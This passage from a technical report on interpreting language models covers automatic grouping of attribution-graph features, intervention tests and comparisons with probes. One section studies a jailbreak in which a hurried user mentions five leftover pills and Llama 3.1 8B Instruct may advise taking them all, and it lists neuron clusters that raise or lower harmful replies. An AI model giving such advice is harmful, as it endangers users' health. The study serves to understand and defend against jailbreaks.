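One language model then proposes descriptions of each cluster, and another uses them to predict the cluster's profile. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values. Arora and colleagues compared these descriptions with those of an expert annotator on eight supernodes for the Dallas prompt. For input tokens, the language model averaged 0.774 and the annotator 0.779. For effects on the output, the language model averaged 0.812 and the annotator 0.648. The language model's score was the best of 20 attempts, and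 the test covered only descriptions, since people had done the grouping.

The researchers also ran the whole pipeline with 64 clusters and tested those clusters on the model. Setting the "Dallas Texas" cluster to zero lowered the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Most clusters had little effect on the most likely output when removed individually.

Arora and colleagues then applied ADAG to a jailbreak, a prompt that leads a model to ignore its safety training. The prompt comes from a hurried user who complains about "ridiculous" advice and mentions five leftover pills, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct may recommend taking them all at once. They traced about 150 variants of the prompt from the last token before the reply and grouped the neurons into 20 clusters. They then set each cluster to zero or doubled it, and used a language model to judge whether the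 replies were harmful, with 50 replies for each setting. The judge rated 28% of replies harmful when the neurons were unchanged.

| Automatic label of the cluster | Harmful replies, cluster set to zero | Harmful replies, cluster doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
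| Unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

The first two clusters plausibly explain the jailbreak. The word "pills" activates neurons that steer the model towards a safe answer, and "ridiculous" activates neurons that work against this. Setting the first cluster to zero also made 21% of the replies incoherent, compared with 5% normally, so part of the effect may come from damage to the model.

The other labels are much less useful. Removing the "unsafe pill advice framing" neurons doubled harmful replies, although the label suggests it would reduce them. "Medication safety deflection" could mean either deflecting a dangerous request or brushing safety aside, and an analyst couldn't tell which without running the test. The researchers think the "urgent medication reminders" neurons are responsible for following instructions in general. An analyst who read only the labels would have misunderstood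 at least two of the five clusters.

ADAG normally compares neurons over many related prompts, while a trace is a single text. An analyst could treat several target tokens as separate contexts, or resample parts of the trace to get variants, but neither is equivalent to the paired prompts in the published tests.

### Grouping by response to varied prompts

Birardi and Paulo determine a feature's role by measuring its activation on several short prompts, a method they call probe prompting. A language model extracts the main concepts from the original prompt and writes four or five variants with similar wording. The pipeline records where each feature peaks in each variant, then uses fixed rules to classify the feature as one of four kinds: a detector for one word, a detector for a concept, a marker of a relationship, or a promoter of an upcoming word ("say X"). Features with the same role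 and name form a supernode.

For example, one feature in the Dallas graph was most active on "is", so it might have detected that word. In the variants, it peaked on "is", "the" and "as", always just before "capital", so the pipeline labelled it "say capital". The rules also make errors easy to trace, because an analyst can see which threshold led to each label.

The Dallas graph from a cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 2 had 1,182 features, and the method grouped 458 of them into eight supernodes. The grouped features carried 53% of the influence from the prompt to the output. In a human-made version on Neuronpedia, 21 features in five supernodes carried 30%. The automatic version carries more of the influence partly because it includes over 20 times as many features.

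The researchers tested the groups by suppressing the features for one state, amplifying those for another and checking whether the model named the second state's capital. With Dallas as the destination, the automatic groups succeeded for 40 of 49 states, the human groups for 38 and random features for none. The human annotation existed only for Dallas, so the automatic method supplied the other state's features in both cases. The difference is too small to show that either grouping is better.

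The success rate was 72.8% over all pairs of states, 77.8% for book characters' authors, 41.7% for company founders and 18.9% for painters' first names. These figures count a swap as successful if any of several combinations of features and strengths worked, so a single attempt would succeed less often. The automatic groups still beat both random features and the most influential features on every topic.

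Processing one entity, including building its graph, took 14 to 24 minutes on an Nvidia L4, a smaller GPU than the H100. At that speed, 400 sentences would take 93 to 160 GPU-hours, even if the graphs were as small as those for short prompts. Designing the variants would be harder. A sentence late in the trace may depend on hundreds of earlier ones, so a short variant without them could activate different features. The analyst could instead keep the preceding text and change one sentence. Replaying and encoding each variant takes only about a second, but the changed sentence may contradict the earlier reasoning.

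### Where automatic readings fail

Ameisen and colleagues tried to form supernodes by clustering decoder vectors or graph connections, and concluded in 2025 that no automated method covered the range of groupings they needed. The three newer methods do better than simple clustering or random groups, but their evaluations rely heavily on questions about capitals. Researchers already know which intermediate step to look for in those questions, whereas reasoning traces are interesting mostly when nobody knows the steps in advance.

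Labels can also be too coarse. When Patel and colleagues ran their pipeline on arithmetic, the labels missed structure that earlier work had found. In the graph for 36 + 59, for example, a supernode called "addition" would merge the separate paths for the sum's size and its last digit. Ameisen and colleagues labelled the features on these paths by plotting their activations over two-digit addition problems, because this separated their roles clearly. Such plots take little computation, but they only help if someone already suspects what the feature does. In a mathematical trace, the analyst might need a different test for each kind of calculation.

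A label based on where a feature is active can get its effect backwards. Lindsey and colleagues often found late-layer features that are active just before a word and make that word less likely. One of them lowers the probability of "Austin" where "Austin" is the likely next word. The passages where it is active would, on their own, suggest the label "say Austin". Checking which tokens the feature promotes and suppresses catches this error, and so does ADAG's clustering, which uses the direction of each neuron's effect.

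Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their grouping ignores each feature's layer and position, as well as the edges between features. Position probably matters more in a long trace. If "17" appears as a wrong result in sentence 12 and as a corrected result in sentence 300, grouping by description would merge the two uses. Splitting the features by sentence before grouping would keep them separate but create more groups to read.

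### Using language models to read the whole trace

Automatic grouping makes it possible to screen many graphs and have a person read only a few. Patel and colleagues built graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia snippets of one or two sentences, leaving out those where the next word was obvious or a common function word. GPT-5 mini annotated each graph, and GPT-5.4 rated how interesting it was. The researchers read the ten most promising and found two worth presenting.

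One graph was for the text "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", which the model continued with "Fork". The graph contained features for rivers, although the text hadn't mentioned water. The full continuation was "Fork of the Flathead River", so the river features may reflect a plan for later words.

Using the same approach on 400 heavily pruned graphs would cost about $20, plus the rating and GPU time. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) takes a related approach to written reasoning, tracing selected reasoning tokens and using the results to build a compact graph for each sentence.

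A language model could also read a table of feature labels for the whole trace, without graphs. The pooled summary with 64 features per layer has about 819,000 entries. At 30 tokens per label, the table would be about 25 million tokens long, far too much to read at once. Keeping only the 20 strongest features per sentence reduces it to 240,000 tokens, which fits in the context window of some current models. An analyst could use this table to choose which sentences to trace, but it would leave out weaker features and contain no evidence about causes.

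For longer texts, Birardi and Paulo suggest as future work that an agent could choose which passage to change next based on the result of the previous test. Replaying the example trace takes a third of a second, so an agent could run many interventions quickly, but the analyst would still have to check that its conclusions followed from the tests.

No published figure shows how long a person needs to check an automatically labelled graph. If a language model selected 20 of the 400 graphs, checking them would take about 3 hours at ten minutes each, or up to 40 hours if the analyst had to redo the reading. The analyst would know little about the 380 rejected graphs. Reading a random ten of those for ten minutes each would add less than two hours. But if none of the ten were interesting, the analyst could conclude with 95% confidence only that no more than about a quarter of the rejected graphs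 were.

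## Testing whether an approximation kept what the analyst needs

Summaries, node limits and grouped positions all discard information, and most of the evidence that the loss is small comes from short texts. Analysts can check the loss on their own material by processing a few traces in full and comparing the results. This takes minutes of GPU time for search and comparison, and a few hours for explanation. For explanation, the analyst also has to change features in the real model, because a small graph can match a larger one even when both misrepresent the model. Figures for the example trace are calculated, and the counts in the worked examples are invented.

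### Search: how many firings the summary finds

The analyst picks traces at random, runs the full dictionary on them and lists every sentence where the feature exceeds a level chosen beforehand. The analyst then searches the summaries of the same traces and counts how many of these known firings turn up. The traces must be picked at random because a test limited to traces the summary flagged would leave out any trace the summary missed entirely.

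Suppose 20 traces contain 50 known firings and a sentence-level summary finds 45 of them. The summary's estimated recall is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of 79% to 96% (by Wilson's method, which suits small samples), so it may miss as many as one firing in five. Narrowing the interval to about three points either side would take around 385 firings, or 154 traces at the same rate, which would still take well under an hour to encode.

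This interval assumes that the 50 firings are independent, but firings in the same trace often share a cause. If the 50 carry only as much information as 25 independent firings, the interval widens to 72% to 97%. The analyst can allow for this by drawing 20 traces with replacement from the original 20, recalculating the share found, and repeating this a thousand times. The spread of the results then reflects differences between traces.

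False alarms need a separate count. If the summary flags 60 sentences, 15 of them are wrong. Those 15 are only 0.2% of the 7,950 sentences without a firing, but a quarter of what the analyst has to read. Over 100,000 traces, the search would return 300,000 sentences, 75,000 of them false. The number of false alarms depends on the pooling rule. A maximum taken from the full features can't show a firing that wasn't in the dictionary's output, so its only errors are firings missed because the summary keeps only the top features. A mean can flag a sentence where the feature is weakly active throughout but never reaches the chosen level.

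Twenty random traces are too few to test a rare feature. If the feature appears in one trace in 1,000, there is a 2% chance that any of the twenty contain it. With a JumpReLU dictionary, the analyst can calculate that one feature on every token using little more compute than the model's own forward pass, so scanning 10,000 traces takes about an hour and should find around ten that contain it.

These tests measure only what the summary lost relative to the dictionary. To check whether the feature tracks the concept the analyst cares about, a person has to read some of the sentences.

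### Comparison: whether the ranking survives

To compare two sets of traces, the analyst usually ranks features by how much their frequency differs between the sets and reads the top of the list. To test whether the summaries preserve that list, the analyst can process a few hundred traces in full, rank the features from both the full data and the summaries, and count how many of the top 100 the two rankings share. A correlation over all features is less useful, because most features barely differ in frequency between the sets and their order is noise.

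To get a baseline for the overlap between the summary and the full ranking, the analyst can split the fully processed traces into two random halves and build a full ranking from each. If those two rankings share 60 of their top 100 features, and the summary and the full ranking share 85, the summary adds less error than the choice of traces does. If the summary and the full ranking share only 40, the summary is losing differences that matter. The analyst should also check that the shared features differ in the same direction in the summary and the full ranking.

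Two further checks catch differences that aren't real. The first randomly shuffles the "correct" and "incorrect" labels among the traces and ranks the features again. The example dictionary has 4.2 million features, so a cutoff that a feature passes by chance one time in 1,000 would let through up to 4,200 of them. The second check deletes a random half of the sentences from the summaries of one set. The content stays the same on average, so any feature that now appears to differ does so because of length.

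### Explanation: comparing a graph with a larger one

For the last token of the example trace, a graph with 7,500 feature nodes takes about 40 minutes. One with 30,000 nodes takes 2.7 hours, so the analyst has time to do this for only about three targets. The analyst then compares the 50 most influential nodes in each graph.

Agreement between the smaller and larger graphs is only weak evidence that the smaller one kept what matters. Both start from the same output and follow the strongest edges first, so the larger graph mostly contains the smaller one, and both can miss a cause that acts through many weak features. An early target gives a better reference because the analyst can compute its full graph. At token 500, a full CLT graph has 50,000 feature nodes and takes about 13 minutes to compute. A limit of 7,500 nodes on the whole trace keeps 0.75% of the feature nodes, which is equivalent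 to 375 nodes at token 500. If a 375-node graph misses important features there, the limit is probably too tight at token 10,000 as well. A good result at token 500 is less conclusive, since token 10,000 has 20 times as much text to draw on.

### Replacement and completeness scores

Two scores measure how much of a graph's influence comes from error nodes. Both use the scaled edges described earlier. As a formula, the replacement score is

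influence from the text's tokens / (influence from the text's tokens + influence from error nodes)

where influence means the total effect on the output over all paths. The completeness score instead looks at one step at a time:

Σ w(v) (1 − e(v)) / Σ w(v)

Here w(v) is the influence of node v on the output, and e(v) is the share of the node's input that comes directly from error nodes.

Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from feature A and 20% from errors, and A gets 80% from tokens and 20% from errors. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The completeness score is 0.8, because each node gets 80% of its input from sources other than errors. If there were five features in a row between the tokens and the output instead of one, completeness would still be 0.8, but replacement would fall to 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26. This is why Ameisen and colleagues measured nearly equal completeness on the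 "telephone" prompt, 0.80 for the CLT and 0.78 for per-layer transcoders, even though the two had such different replacement scores.

Node limits and pruning lower both the replacement and completeness scores. When Lindsey and colleagues prune a node, they add its contribution to the error node at the same layer and position. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' acronym graphs, completeness fell from 0.87 with 236 nodes to 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27. In a node-limited graph, features that haven't had a backward pass count as errors, so expanding more nodes can only raise the replacement score. The analyst can plot that score against the node limit to see where it levels off.

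Neuronpedia can also compute the scores for a hand-made subgraph. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) defines these subgraph scores so that only features the user has grouped count as explained. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score their own simplified diagrams because they had deliberately left out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that mark a prompt as mathematical.

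A high score doesn't show that the original model works the way the graph describes, because both scores are calculated entirely within the rewritten model. Lindsey and colleagues fine-tuned transcoders for GPT-2 so that a model running on them, with no error correction, would predict more like the original. This reduced the divergence between the two models' predictions from 0.33 to 0.20, but slightly worsened the replacement score, from 0.723 to 0.705.

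In a long trace, a graph that shows only the model copying its own earlier result can have a replacement score close to 1, because the score counts a path as explained once it reaches any token in the text, including one the model wrote. Neither score covers attention, which the graph holds fixed.

### Changing features in the real model

The stronger test is to change a feature in the original model and see whether the output moves as the graph predicts. The circuit-tracer library by Hanna and colleagues takes a feature's layer, position and number and the value it should have, and returns the new logits and feature activations. An analyst can use it like this:

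1. Choose a feature from the graph and a later feature or output that it affects through at least one other feature.
2. Write down the expected direction of the effect, how strongly to change the feature and at which layers.
3. Make the change, replay the trace and record the result.
4. Do the same with equally active features that the graph ranks as unimportant.
5. Repeat with the attention patterns free to change.

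Step 1 matters because Ameisen and colleagues point out that experiments of this kind nearly always confirm a direct edge when attention is frozen. The edge is the linear effect of one feature on another, and the experiment applies that same effect. The experiment is a real test only of indirect effects, such as A exciting B, which then excites C.

Writing down the settings first prevents the analyst from searching for ones that work. Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values to change the output, and they typically tried several layer ranges and used the one with the largest effect. In the acronym example, setting the "say _A" feature to −1 times its original value did little, while −5 times had a clear effect. One sensible reason they give is that each feature is only part of a mechanism, but a search over strengths and layers will also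 find some effect for many irrelevant features. An analyst who does search should run the same search on the features in step 4.

Replaying the example trace takes a third of a second, so testing 50 features and 50 controls, with and without frozen attention, takes about a minute. If a test shows no effect, the graph may still be right, because repeated results in the trace can hide an effect, as they can when the analyst removes sentences. The analyst can check for this by suppressing the features at every copy of the result at once.

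### How far Anthropic's predictions held

Ameisen and colleagues removed every feature in turn on 20 prompts and measured how much the output distribution changed. A feature's total influence in the graph predicted the change better than its direct edge to the output, and both predicted it better than the size of its activation. They also took pairs of features, removed the earlier one and measured the effect on the later one. This effect had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence between the two features in the graph. These results support using influence to choose which features to examine, but with a correlation of that size, the graph still gets many individual pairs wrong.

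They then made the same change to the rewritten model and the original and compared their responses layer by layer. One layer after the change, the responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The normalised squared error was about 0.4, which is what two responses of equal size would give at that similarity. So one layer on, the rewritten model seems to get the size of the response about right and its direction roughly right.

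Ameisen and colleagues report that the rewritten model's predictions get worse with each layer after a change. They are reasonably good a few layers later and much worse many layers later. The predicted direction worsens gradually, while the predicted size can be badly wrong, especially with larger dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues suspect the size goes wrong because the rewritten model holds the internal rescaling factors fixed. Per-layer transcoders were more accurate one layer after the change, but their errors accumulated slightly faster.

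An analyst should therefore trust claims about neighbouring layers more than claims about a chain from layer 3 to layer 30, and test long chains in pieces. The tests used short sequences and kept attention frozen in both models, so they don't show how well the predictions hold when a change early in a trace alters what the model attends to thousands of tokens later.

### Features near the cutoff

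A graph's predictions can be wrong because it contains only the features that were active before the change. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured what this omits when the dictionary uses the top-k rule.

In a dictionary that keeps the two highest-scoring features per token, features A, B and C might have scores of 5.0, 3.0 and 2.9, so only A and B are active. If an intervention at an earlier layer lowers B's score by 0.2, the graph predicts that B's value falls to 2.8 and nothing else changes. But C now outranks B, so B's value drops to 0 and C's rises from 0 to 2.9. A change of 0.2 in one score has changed two feature values by about 3 each.

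Li defines a feature's margin as the distance between its score and the score at which it would enter or leave the active set. The experiments set one feature at a time to zero in public SAEs for Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, two very small open models. This changed which features were active at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. The features that entered or left made up about three quarters or more of the total change, measured by squared size.

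The error measure is the size of the prediction's error divided by the size of the true change, so a perfect prediction scores 0 and predicting no change scores 1.

| Dictionary rule | Intervention | Fixed set of active features | Features selected again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, five public SAE pairs | feature set to zero | 0.74 to 0.80 | 0.03 to 0.13 |
| Top-k, five public SAE pairs | feature reduced by 10% | 0.01 to 0.02 | 0.01 or less |
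| ReLU (keeps every positive score), one pair | feature set to zero | 0.08 | 0.02 |

The last column shows Li's correction, the margin graph, which predicts the change in every feature's score, whether or not the feature is active, and then reapplies the top-k rule. The ReLU row shows that the problem comes mainly from the sharp cutoff, because a ReLU feature that crosses zero changes only slightly. A JumpReLU feature jumps when it crosses its threshold but doesn't push another feature out, so its error may fall between those for ReLU and top-k. Li didn't measure any JumpReLU dictionaries.

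The correction helps less when the analyst changes many features at once, as in a typical supernode experiment. With SAEs that Li trained, the margin graph's error rose from 0.29 when two features were changed to 0.46 when 16 were changed, compared with 0.55 for the fixed set. On one public pair with 16 active features per token, the margin graph was slightly worse than the fixed set when all 16 were removed.

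Running the model again avoids the problem, and it was also faster in most of Li's timings. For 48 interventions at one position, exact recomputation took 2.9 milliseconds on an Nvidia A100 GPU and the margin graph took 10.3. The margin graph was still slower at 768 interventions, the largest number tried, but on an Apple M4 chip it became faster at 192. These timings cover a single step between layers in a tiny model, but the arithmetic for the example trace leads to a similar conclusion. A full replay shows the effect of one change on everything after it and takes about as long as one full backward pass, so 7,500 replays take the same 40 minutes as a 7,500-node graph. Replaying is therefore the better choice when there are fewer changes to test. Keeping the scores of inactive features for a whole graph would also be impractical, since there are about 2,000 times as many of them as active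 ones.

Better predictions of feature values didn't give better predictions of the output. Li inserted the predicted values back into Pythia-70M on a subject-verb agreement task and measured the change in the model's preference for the correct verb. The average error was 0.146 logits for the fixed set and 0.285 for the margin graph, which was worse than the 0.237 from predicting no change. When one feature replaces another, the dictionary's reconstruction moves further than the model's own activation, and the part it fails to reconstruct shifts to compensate. The insertion kept that part at its old value, as an attribution graph does with its error nodes. This is one task on one small model, but it gives good reason to judge an explanation by the real model's output and not by feature values alone.

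A similar effect makes it harder to compare graphs from different dictionaries. Li trained SAEs from different random starting points and rewrote the features of one SAE as combinations of another's. This reproduced 85% of the first SAE's graph when the second SAE kept all its features, but only 47% when it kept just the active ones. Most of the loss came from features just below the cutoff. If two dictionaries give different top nodes for the same target, the analyst should compare what the nodes represent before deciding that the explanations conflict.

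### Probes and text readers on the same question

A summary that preserves everything the dictionary captured may still be wrong for the analyst's task. Two alternatives that need fewer resources are a linear probe and a language model that reads the text.

The probe's advantage is that the analyst trains it on labelled examples of the concept, instead of hoping that the dictionary contains a matching feature. It doesn't save compute, since applying a probe takes as much work as checking a single JumpReLU feature. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared probes trained on SAE features with logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, across 113 datasets. On average, the SAE probes did worse in every setting, including the difficult ones where the researchers had expected them to help. Adding SAE probes to the methods a practitioner could choose from brought no consistent overall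 gain.

*Position* (2025) replies that these evaluations, along with others in which prompting or fine-tuning beat SAEs at steering a model, all involve acting on a known concept, where someone has already decided what to detect or produce. It does not dispute that simpler methods do better on those tasks, but argues that SAEs are useful for discovering concepts that nobody specified, such as those that predict engagement with news headlines.

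The distinction is sound, but it doesn't settle how much SAEs add to discovery. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* also examined two uses that had looked promising for SAEs, identifying problems in datasets and detecting attributes spread over several tokens, and improved baselines matched SAEs on both. However, Zhao and colleagues' classifier based on attribution graphs beat probes on raw activations at detecting wrong reasoning steps. None of these comparisons used reasoning traces of 10,000 tokens.

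At the labelling-agent prices quoted earlier, having GPT-4o mini read the text costs about $0.35 per million tokens, which is about a third of a cent for the example trace and about $350 for 100,000 traces. Reading needs no dictionary, labelled examples or access to the model that wrote the trace. Lindsey and colleagues note that researchers discovered in-context learning (picking up a task from examples in the prompt) and unfaithful written reasoning through purely behavioural experiments. But reading can't reveal an influence that doesn't appear in the text, such as the unmentioned hints in Macar and colleagues' experiments.

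A fair test gives all the tools the same traces and has a person label the sentences that express the concept. The known firings from the search test can't serve as the answer key because the dictionary produced them. Suppose the person labels 50 sentences, of which the dictionary finds 45 and the text reader finds 42. If five were found only by the dictionary and two only by the reader, only those seven sentences help show which tool is better. If the tools were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance 45% of the time, so the analyst could reasonably pick whichever is easier to run.

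When comparing two sets of traces without a specific concept to look for, the analyst can ask a language model to read samples from both and propose differences, and take an equal number of proposals from the feature ranking. The analyst can then test all the proposals on new traces that neither method used.

Explanation has no agreed benchmark of this kind. Lindsey and colleagues list as open questions whether a language model could guess the causal graph of a task, and how to measure the time from noticing a behaviour to finding a correct explanation for it. An analyst can test the first question on a small scale by asking a language model, before computing the graph, which earlier results the target token depends on and what would happen if each one changed. Where the guess and the graph disagree, the analyst can intervene in the real model to see which is right. If they agree on nearly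 every target, the analyst could have skipped most of the graphs.
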